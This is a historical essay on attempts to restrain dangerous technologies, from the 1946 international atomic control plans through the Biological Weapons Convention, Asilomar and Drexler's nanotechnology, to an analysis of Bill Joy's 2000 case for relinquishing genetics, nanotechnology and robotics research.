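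In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first considered the obvious scheme, in which governments would outlaw the bomb and inspectors would look for cheating. They concluded unanimously that it offered no prospect of security. Much of the work that leads to nuclear power also leads to a bomb, so a government could legally do most of the work for a bomb before breaking the agreement. One type of uranium plant alone would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Talented scientists would not want such dreary work, and an agency that did no research would not recognise a factory of a new design. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

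They proposed instead to take the dangerous activities away from individual countries. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, and would own and run the plants that produced material for bombs. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine and research. The authority would also develop nuclear power, partly because constructive work would attract the experts it needed to stay ahead of anyone trying to evade its controls.

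This arrangement would make violations much easier to detect. Under an ordinary ban, inspectors who found a uranium mine would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the ore. Under the consultants' plan, only the authority could legally run such a mine, so a mine run by anyone else would be a violation whatever its purpose. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act alone or together. They would also spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

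The plan depended on uranium being indispensable to atomic energy, which meant the authority could control the bomb by controlling one metal. The consultants noted that security would be far harder if atomic energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material", a possibility that Bostrom later explored in a thought experiment called "easy nukes".

Joy called the plan a form of relinquishment, which was true for national governments, but humanity as a whole would have kept the technology. Acheson's committee even expected the authority to take over research on atomic explosives in the final stage.

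The United States would have given up its monopoly early, although the consultants thought it was bound to lose it anyway. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The committee left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and this became a central difficulty in the negotiations.

### What Baruch changed, and why the talks failed

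President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), Baruch kept the international authority but said that it could either own or control the dangerous activities. His main addition was punishment for specific offences, such as possessing a bomb, and he proposed that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalties.

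Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out supervision afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The American plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened their mines and industries to the authority, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone knew how to check on the Soviet Union.

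In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council could not agree on it. By May 1948 the commission had admitted a stalemate, and the talks ended in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet test.

Some writers blame Baruch's penalties for the plan's failure. Joy cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought the penalties doomed the plan but that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. The penalties also added little to the original design, which relied on early warning and let states respond without waiting for a vote. Wu criticises the American negotiators for trusting too much in a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. But the Soviet Union was working hard on its own bomb,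 so better drafting would probably not have brought agreement.

The failure exposed a problem with international ownership. States had to create the authority voluntarily, and the state that felt weakest had the most reason to refuse. Russell suggested several times in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, even though this risked the kind of war that the authority was supposed to prevent.

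### Refusing to take part

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chose to withhold his own work, which he could do without anyone else's consent. When an engineer working on guided missiles asked for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government during the war, Wiener refused. *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947. In it, he argued that the atomic scientists had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He said he did not intend to publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

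Wiener acknowledged in the same letter that the engineer could ask the government for the paper, so his refusal did little to delay any missile. He could still withhold his future ideas and personal help, and publishing the letter encouraged other scientists to consider doing the same.

Oppenheimer took longer to express doubts. In November 1945 he said that a scientist must believe that knowledge, and the power it gives, has intrinsic value to humanity, and must help spread knowledge and be "willing to take the consequences". In a lecture published in 1948, he said that "the physicists have known sin". Joy presents this as a new stage in his thinking, but Oppenheimer could admit guilt without concluding that the research should have stopped. That year he still looked to international collaboration for a remedy. In an article quoted by Wu, he wrote that atomic energy was well suited to such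 collaboration because the field had no existing national patterns of control.

Oppenheimer came closer to arguing for relinquishment over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 he chaired the scientific advisory committee that unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. Fermi, who had dismissed Szilard's plea for secrecy ten years earlier, joined Isidor Rabi in a separate opinion that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. This time the scientists had an official role and made their case before anyone had built the weapon, but they could still only advise.

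Later writers inherited two models from these years, individual refusal and international ownership. Joy's readiness to give up his own work resembles the choice Rotblat and Wiener made, while Bostrom's global institution is more like the international authority proposed in 1946.

### Von Neumann's doubts and the first Pugwash conference

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the plutonium bomb, thought prohibition was the wrong approach. In June 1955, while serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission, he published "Can We Survive Technology?" in *Fortune*. He agreed that the danger was severe, because weapons and other technologies, perhaps soon including deliberate control of the climate, were becoming too powerful for a world of small, separate nations.

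He had several objections to banning the worst of them. He thought the branches of science were so intertwined that only a halt to all technological progress would work in the long run. He also thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". As evidence, he cited military secrecy, which in his experience kept classified science separate from open science for perhaps five years. He expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within about a decade. He also considered prohibition contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age.

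Von Neumann's argument is strongest against banning whole fields of research. It is weaker against the 1946 plan. The authority would have controlled a scarce metal and the large plants that processed it, so nobody would have had to sort good knowledge from bad. Von Neumann offered little in place of prohibition. He thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance, and recommended making a long series of small decisions with patience, flexibility and intelligence.

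The following month Russell released a manifesto he had written, which Einstein had signed days before his death. Nine other scientists signed it, including Rotblat and Joliot, who had rejected Szilard's pact in 1939. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Like von Neumann, they doubted that a ban would be enough. They argued that if war broke out, both sides would start making the bombs again, because if only one side made them, it would win. They still supported an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, because it could reduce tension and the fear of a sudden attack, but they thought that only abolishing war would remove the danger.

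The manifesto also called for a conference of scientists. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting, Rotblat was one of the main organisers, and Szilard attended. The participants discussed radiation hazards, arms control and the responsibilities of scientists. They did not represent their governments, so they could talk more freely than diplomats but could not commit their governments to anything. The meetings continued for decades, and many historians credit them with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed governments to test underground and to keep building bombs.

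## Biological weapons, gene splicing and early nanotechnology, 1969–1999

In the summer of 1963, while American officials were in Moscow negotiating that test ban, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was a consultant at their agency in Washington. His job was to study nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead.

When Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, a colonel showed him a building where the army made anthrax spores and explained that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, Meselson recalled that he soon saw the low cost as a reason to stop making biological weapons. A country that can afford hydrogen bombs should want weapons of mass destruction to stay too expensive for almost everyone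 else.

### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

Six years passed before a president acted on the argument. Richard Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser, and Meselson sent Kissinger a series of papers. Nixon ordered the first thorough review of the biological programme in fifteen years. On 25 November 1969, he announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without conditions, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence.

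Three months later Nixon also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, and Kissinger proposed a compromise that would have allowed toxins made by chemists. By Meselson's account, Nixon chose the complete ban because of a line Meselson had borrowed from a newspaper editorial: how could a president renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism"?

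Joy took his account of the decision from Meselson's talk *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (1999). American tests had shown that biological weapons could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas. Because they were hard to develop but easy to copy, American research was making it easier for others to acquire them. By the end of the Second World War, Fort Detrick had some 250 buildings and 3,400 staff. In the 1950s the army secretly released non-infectious aerosols 173 times in Minneapolis, St Louis and Winnipeg to work out how many anthrax bombs it would need to attack Soviet cities.

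Other considerations made the decision easier. According to the National Security Archive, the Vietnam War had intensified public criticism of the programme, and the administration urgently wanted to answer that criticism. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its weapons. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal, so it lost little military power.

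### A treaty without inspectors

Nixon also backed a British proposal for the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, reports 189 member states on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

The treaty defines what it bans by purpose. Under Article I of *BTWC Text* (1972), governments may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, or have weapons designed to deliver them. The wording allows vaccine research, but it means that the same flask of anthrax can be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this problem by making any privately run uranium mine a violation, whatever its owners intended.

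Meselson notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came with no organisation, budget, inspections or sanctions. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had a veto.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the treaty but broke it on a huge scale. Its biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s but had stagnated by the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later claimed that the military had considered shutting it down. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leadership, much of the credit for reviving it.

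Soviet genetics was far behind the West's, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Colleagues thought he mainly wanted money and influence for his science. He supposedly remarked that the party would refuse to pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal. The leadership approved a vast new programme between 1969 and 1971, probably before the treaty, and kept it going afterwards.

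Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned the full extent of this work only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. The security service told weapons scientists that the programme was continuing, and when a Soviet delegation toured the former American laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence had contributed to these doubts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the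 United States had a secret biological programme. The two historians call this "a horrendous mistake".

They also found that a Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American one whose design the United States had declassified in the 1970s. This supports Meselson's point that others could easily copy the weapons. It also shows that giving up a technology after developing it doesn't remove the designs.

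In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed nearly 70 people downwind. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and Meselson himself found this plausible in the 1980s. Outsiders could not prove the military origin until the 1990s, when a team led by Meselson and his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, gathered the evidence, as Harvard Magazine's *Battling Bioterrorism* (2002) recounts. A well-run secret laboratory with no fatal leak would have been much harder to detect.

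President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, but later Russian officials went back to denying it. In April 2021 the US State Department explicitly assessed for the first time that Russia still had an offensive programme, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*.

### How far the example goes

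The American decision is good evidence that a powerful state will sometimes give up a weapon without waiting for its rivals if it concludes that the weapon makes it less safe. It is much weaker evidence that states will give up something they badly want. Nixon gave up a weapon that his generals had hardly asked for, whereas Joy hoped to limit technologies with huge commercial and medical value.

The treaty also failed in the case that mattered most, because the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers, ignored it. Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he heard from a former Soviet negotiator. Governments usually decide on such programmes in committee, and if a treaty exists, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen to other negotiations if the cheating is discovered. That may well deter some governments.

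Meselson also found it encouraging that the only known use of biological weapons in war in modern times was by the Japanese army in Manchuria. But countries had shown this restraint since well before the 1972 convention, so the convention cannot be the only reason for it.

Governments did better at verifying the ban on chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, about 200 trained inspectors made some 350 inspections in the treaty's first few years and visited 34 storage sites holding about eight million munitions. Chemical companies helped design the procedures, partly to improve their industry's bad reputation. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Even so, Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty. Giordano notes in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* that European governments have accused Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei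 Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin.

Diplomats tried to add similar inspections to the biological treaty. The American drug industry's trade association assumed that factory visits would hurt its members. After the United States had left the talks, the head of Merck, a large drug company, told Meselson that he would have welcomed the visits because a factory had few secrets worth stealing, but that he would not open his research laboratories. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that the chief American delegate, John Bolton, called the proposed agreement "dead" in November 2001. The Merck executive's refusal to open his laboratories matters for Joy's proposal because anyone enforcing limits on knowledge would need to inspect research laboratories most of all.

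### The pause on gene splicing

American biologists worried that the techniques Ovchinnikov promoted for weapons could cause accidents. These techniques join genetic material from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the altered bacterium might escape and spread, so Berg put the experiment off. By 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a simpler way to make recombinant DNA that many laboratories could use.

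In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked only for caution with other animal DNA. Nobody had the power to enforce the request, but researchers appear to have respected it.

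The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories kept at lower air pressure, so that air would leak in rather than out. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend entirely on people avoiding mistakes. The participants agreed to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with genes from the most dangerous germs.

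The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them risked losing their grants, though private companies did not have to follow them. The agency began to relax the rules within three years, as experience and further tests suggested the early fears had been exaggerated.

Asilomar was a short delay followed by regulation, and the biologists gave up almost nothing permanently. It worked where Szilard's 1939 pact had failed, but under easier conditions. The biologists were not facing a war, they could still publish, and they had to wait only a few months. A large public funder could also enforce the rules afterwards.

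Critics objected that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had decided when they were safe enough, and that the organisers had left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Watson, by contrast, came to regret having supported the pause at all.

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of residents to study the matter. After months of testimony, the residents recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. Their conclusion was close to the scientists' own, which suggests that the Asilomar rules were reasonable, but it doesn't resolve Kennedy's complaint about who had the right to choose.

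### Jonas and the worse forecast

Berg and his colleagues had paused because they could not estimate the danger. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas offered a general rule for such cases in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when experts disagree about a technology that might have catastrophic effects, decision-makers should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one.

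Jonas had several reasons. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive its many errors, but modern technology takes large steps quickly, and a single error may be fatal. People can also choose freely whether to begin using a technology, but they then come to depend on it and find it hard to turn back. His main reason was moral. A person may gamble with his own property, and sometimes with other people's, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, because future people cannot consent and would lose everything. Jonas allowed a statesman to take extreme risks to save a nation from destruction, but never merely to make life better.

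This reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer would have to show that disaster was not a serious possibility, while a critic would need only a credible account of how disaster might happen.

The objection to such a rule is that it can forbid anything. Someone can imagine a disaster resulting from almost any new technology, and also from not having it. A government that bans genetic engineering to prevent an artificial plague may lack a vaccine when a natural plague arrives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later objected that strong forms of the precautionary principle would forbid regulation as well as the things it regulates.

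The objection only partly applies to Jonas's rule, because he limited it to dangers that threaten humanity as a whole, and most technologies pose no such danger. The rule doesn't help when both choices carry that kind of danger, and then there seems to be no alternative to estimating how likely each danger is. Jonas looked mainly to governments for restraint, and he worried that democracies would struggle to demand sacrifices for people who could not yet vote. He even considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might do better, which alarmed many of his readers.

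### Drexler's assemblers

Jonas's rule would clearly apply to the technology described in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler, an American engineer, imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing atoms one at a time. They could make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves.

Drexler used a calculation to show both how fast copying is and what stops it. If each assembler took 1,000 seconds to make another, a single assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. In under a day the machines would weigh a ton, and in under two days they would outweigh the Earth, except that they would run out of raw materials long before then.

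The danger comes from machines that can find their raw materials in nature. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread on the wind and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo" problem. The machines need not be gray or sticky, but the name conveys that they could outcompete living things and still be worthless.

Drexler nevertheless thought that suppressing the technology would fail. If some researchers refused to work on assemblers, others would continue, and a country that banned the work would fall behind its rivals. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find small, easily hidden laboratories. Chemistry, biotechnology and computing were also all leading towards assemblers anyway. He wanted democracies to get there first, preferably in cooperation, and to use their lead to prepare defences. Early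 experiments could take place in tiny sealed laboratories that would destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them.

Drexler's long-term defence was the "active shield", an artificial immune system that Joy later rejected as too dangerous in itself. Its builders would also need advanced nanotechnology before anyone else could misuse it. The plan therefore depends on careful people winning a race, and racing tends to make people less careful. But Drexler's objection to a ban is serious, and the Soviet biological programme, which was growing in secret as he wrote, is a good example of what he feared.

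Drexler later came to think that the accident was easy to avoid. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need free-roaming replicators, since fixed machines in a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. Someone could still build a replicator as a weapon, if such a thing is possible.

### Sagan, Bethe and Leslie

By the 1990s, several writers were treating these dangers as parts of one problem. The astronomer Carl Sagan, in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), imagined many planets on which intelligent beings discover science and suddenly gain the power to destroy themselves. In a passage that Joy quotes, some of these civilizations set limits on "what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through their "time of perils", while others perish.

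Sagan's picture is speculative, since nobody knows of any civilization but ours. It also makes the hopeful assumption that the danger is temporary, which would mean people need exceptional restraint only for a limited time. But if each new invention can bring a new danger, they will need that restraint for as long as they keep inventing.

Sagan applied the idea to asteroids. Any system that could push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth could also push a harmless one onto it. Because large impacts are so rare, he thought misuse was the greater danger for the time being. He recommended tracking asteroids but putting off developing the means to move them, a rare case of someone arguing to delay a technology meant only to save lives.

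Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In 1995, fifty years after Hiroshima, he called on all scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from developing, improving or making nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He wanted the whole profession to refuse such work, as Rotblat and Wiener had each done individually. He had no way to enforce this, and in 1998 India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. In a 1997 letter to President Clinton, he urged the government not to fund even computer experiments or creative thinking aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapon. This was close to Joy's position, because Bethe now wanted to stop some work while it was still only an idea.

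In *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie surveyed threats ranging from nuclear war and disease to nanotechnology, and put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more over the next five centuries. Spread evenly, 30 per cent comes to about 7 per cent per century. Joy quoted Leslie's figure without the time span, which makes the danger sound more immediate. Leslie did not calculate the figure from data, so it is best read as one well-informed person's judgement.

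He thought the risk should be put substantially higher by anyone who accepted the "doomsday argument", which he had developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that a person is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. If there will be *N* humans in total, the chance of having any particular place is 1/*N*. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today is roughly the 100 billionth. Having that place is a thousand times more likely if the final total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. A person who began by giving the smaller total a 1 per cent chance and the larger one 99 per cent would have to raise the chance of the smaller total to about 91 per cent.

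Many philosophers reject the first step, because nobody picked us at random from a list that includes people who do not yet exist. Leslie thought the argument would be weaker if the future is not yet settled, because there would then be no fixed total number of people to sample from.

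## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment, 2000

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the cover story of *Wired*'s April 2000 issue, Bill Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could wipe out humanity, and that people should therefore stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. He drew on Sagan, Bethe and Leslie.

Markoff (2000) noted in a news report when the magazine went on sale that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy belonged to neither group. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had led the design of a version of the Unix operating system that became standard in universities. In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, where he helped design processors and the Java programming language, and by 2000 he was its chief scientist. That same March, *Fortune* ran a much more cheerful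 cover article by him on digital technology. He explained that it dealt with the industry's short-term concerns, while the *Wired* article dealt with long-term forces that would be harder to control.

### A conversation in a hotel bar

Joy traced his alarm to a conference in the autumn of 1998. He was in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument with Searle from a panel earlier that day. Kurzweil thought people would become robots or merge with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always regarded such robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who had invented the first reading machine for the blind, and was surprised to hear him treat them as a near-term possibility. Searle's objection does little to lessen the concern, since a machine does not have to be conscious to be dangerous.

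Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One long passage disturbed Joy, and readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski had written it. It came from a 35,000-word manifesto that Kaczynski had sent to two American newspapers in 1995, with a threat to intensify his killings. By then his bombs had killed three people and wounded 23, according to *The Unabomber's Ethics*. The newspapers published the manifesto under duress.

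In the passage, Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists had built machines that could do everything better than people. He then considered who would make the decisions:

- If the machines do, nobody can predict what will happen. People would not hand over power deliberately, and the machines would not seize it. But people would let machines decide more and more, because the results were better, until society became too complicated for anyone else to run. Turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".
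- If people keep control, a tiny elite will run the large systems and will no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A kinder one might reduce the birth rate until the others died out, or keep them healthy and occupied, like domestic animals.

Samuel Butler's fictional treatise had made much the same case about dependence, including the warning that people could no longer survive without their machines. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning and thought he had to confront it. In Reiss's interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy said he wished online readers of the essay could more easily tell his words from Kaczynski's.

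Joy shared the passage with friends and watched their reactions when they learned who had written it. He found similar thinking in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher, who compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years of the arrival of slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would drive the price of energy and space beyond what people could pay. He thought governments could tax the robots' output to support people, perhaps for a long while. The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, which is close to what Kaczynski feared.

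Joy also recalled Frank Herbert's 1982 novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a new disease that kills widely but selectively. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

Herbert's biologist and Kaczynski's dependent society represent very different dangers. The first is a deliberate attack by one person, while the second could come about without anyone breaking a law, as people delegate more of their decisions or as an elite stops needing other people. Joy's case for relinquishment is mostly about attacks and accidents, although the passage that prompted it is about dependence. A ban on designing new diseases would not stop people from handing their decisions to machines.

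Joy gave a short version of his argument in an October 1999 talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He warned that powerful technologies would become small and portable enough for small groups to use. He also suggested that intelligent life is probably rare in the universe, which gives people an extra reason to look after it. He asked only for a discussion of what humanity wants to become, and did not propose giving up any technology. By the following spring he had decided that relinquishment was the "only realistic alternative".

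### The argument

Joy wrote his essay as a personal narrative, with digressions on his grandmother, *Star Trek* and Michelangelo. Its main argument has six steps:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he abbreviated to GNR, can produce things that copy themselves, so a small act or accident can do enormous harm.
2. Using them will take knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities, so individuals will be able to do it.
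3. Companies are developing them for profit, and nobody can neatly separate their civil uses from their military ones.
4. People cannot solve the problem by leaving Earth.
5. Defensive shields will not work in time, or will be as dangerous as the threat.
6. People should therefore limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

In *Killjoy*, an interview Salon published in April 2000, Joy listed seven ways GNR differed from nuclear technology. Several repeat the steps above, but he also stressed how fast the technologies were advancing and how hard it would be to undo a mistake. He said that even a nuclear war would not end all life, whereas nobody could retrieve something deadly that had escaped into the environment. He also said that the technologies blur the line between machines and living things, and that nobody could foresee their results in detail.

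### Things that copy themselves

Self-copying is the most important idea in the essay, because Joy thought all three fields had it in common. He explained it most clearly to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*. A factory makes a bomb and someone else has to set it off, but a flu virus uses its victim's body to make more of itself. He said a self-copying robot would be almost like a wild species, such as the rabbit. Once released, it would spread until it reached "some sort of limit".

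The idea applies to the three fields in very different ways:

| Field | What would copy itself | Position in 2000 | What a small group would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | A virus or bacterium | Living things already did this, and biologists had been altering them since the 1970s | Training, a laboratory and biological samples |
| Nanotechnology | An assembler | Nobody had built one | A working design, which nobody had |
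| Robotics | A robot that builds robots | No robot could do this unaided | Metals, computer chips, power and factories |

Genetics fits Joy's argument best, but even there, an organism isn't dangerous just because it can copy itself. A disease also has to spread easily and do serious harm, and an altered organism may survive less well than its natural relatives. The biologists at Asilomar relied on this last point when they chose weakened bacteria for their experiments.

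Of Joy's three technologies, robotics least fits his argument that individuals could use self-replicating technology to cause mass harm. Joy wrote that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only "a small step" to a robot species. But people are intelligent and still cannot build a computer chip without a huge industry behind them. A robot would need the same industry or a replacement for it. In the scenario Joy took from Hans Moravec, robots drive out humanity by competing in markets, which would take many companies and could not be arranged by one person.

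Intelligent software could copy itself far more easily than a robot could, but Joy thought copying in computer networks was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or a network. He underestimated the harm even ordinary software could do, since hospitals and power stations depend on networks. In 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

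A reader could therefore accept Joy's argument about engineered diseases and reject it for the other fields. Joy moved in this direction. In a speech at Harvard in May 2000, he called engineered germs the most immediate threat, according to Castillo's *Chief Sun Scientist Worries About Technology's Effects*. In his 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, the danger he described was a pandemic.

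### Knowledge without rare materials

The planners of 1946 had hoped to control the atomic bomb by controlling uranium. Joy thought this approach would not work for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). He coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for mass killing that requires know-how but no scarce ingredient, and noted that people can copy ideas freely.

Joy wrote that such accidents and abuses "are widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". This was premature, because his own forecasts put assemblers up to 20 years away and intelligent robots about 30. On genetics, he conceded to Walker that biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, but he expected the work to move onto computers, which would lower the barrier for newcomers until it disappeared.

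Joy's argument is weakest where it moves from designing a germ to making one. He told Salon that if everybody had a computer a million times as powerful, "crazy people" could design new diseases and build them. A faster computer helps with the design, but somebody still has to grow the organism, keep it alive and spread it, and people learn much of that by practice. The Soviet Union had nearly 50 institutes and factories working on the problem. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and apparently infected nobody.

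These examples show that know-how was an obstacle in the twentieth century, but not that it will remain one. Companies can sell DNA to order, and a contagious disease requires much less equipment than a stockpile of anthrax because its victims spread it. Joy was right about the direction of change. He gave no evidence that the obstacle would vanish, but his argument requires only that it shrink enough for a few capable people to overcome it.

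### Work done for profit

Joy thought that commercial development made genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) more dangerous. The products would be extremely lucrative, competitors would push each other to go faster, and nobody would profit from publicising the risks. He noted that the makers of the atomic bomb could point to a war and a terrible enemy, whereas habit, desire and the economic system drove the new race.

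The profit motive also makes relinquishment much harder. A government can close its own weapons laboratory, as Nixon did, but it would have to force thousands of companies to give up products their customers want. Joy told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in these developments in the commercial world. If he was right, his reason for thinking relinquishment necessary is also a reason to think it will fail.

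Joy was less clear about whether companies were the danger. "I'm not worried about the commercial companies," he told Salon, explaining that he could imagine managing a limited number of firms with disastrous technologies, but not a world where every individual had them. But in the interview with Walker, published the same year, he said he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result.

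Both fears are reasonable, but they lead to different policies. If the danger is a murderous individual, companies could continue the research and keep their tools and results secret. Secrecy would not help if an honest company could cause the disaster by accident, and it might hide the mistake from outsiders who could have spotted it. Only stopping or strictly supervising the research would address both dangers.

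### Leaving Earth and building shields

Joy considered two ways to keep the technologies and survive them. The first was to colonise other star systems with machines that copy themselves as they travel. He asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, most of humanity, and suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them.

His first point is about fairness, and it doesn't show that colonies would fail to preserve the species. A colony far enough away could survive a plague that killed everyone on Earth. A simpler objection is that the scheme relies on self-copying machines, so people would have to build one of the things Joy feared before they could use it to escape.

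Joy compared the other possibility, defence, with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought a local system might let through only a few per cent of missiles but called a national umbrella "nonsense". Clarke suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles. Joy had a similar objection to Drexler's active shield. He then extended the conclusion to genetics and robotics in a single paragraph.

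That extension is too hasty, because vaccines defend against disease and are nowhere near as dangerous as a plague. Joy told Walker that a defence has to be perfect, but this is truer of defences against missiles than of defences against germs. A missile that gets through destroys its target however many others the defenders stop, while a germ that gets through still has to spread to other people.

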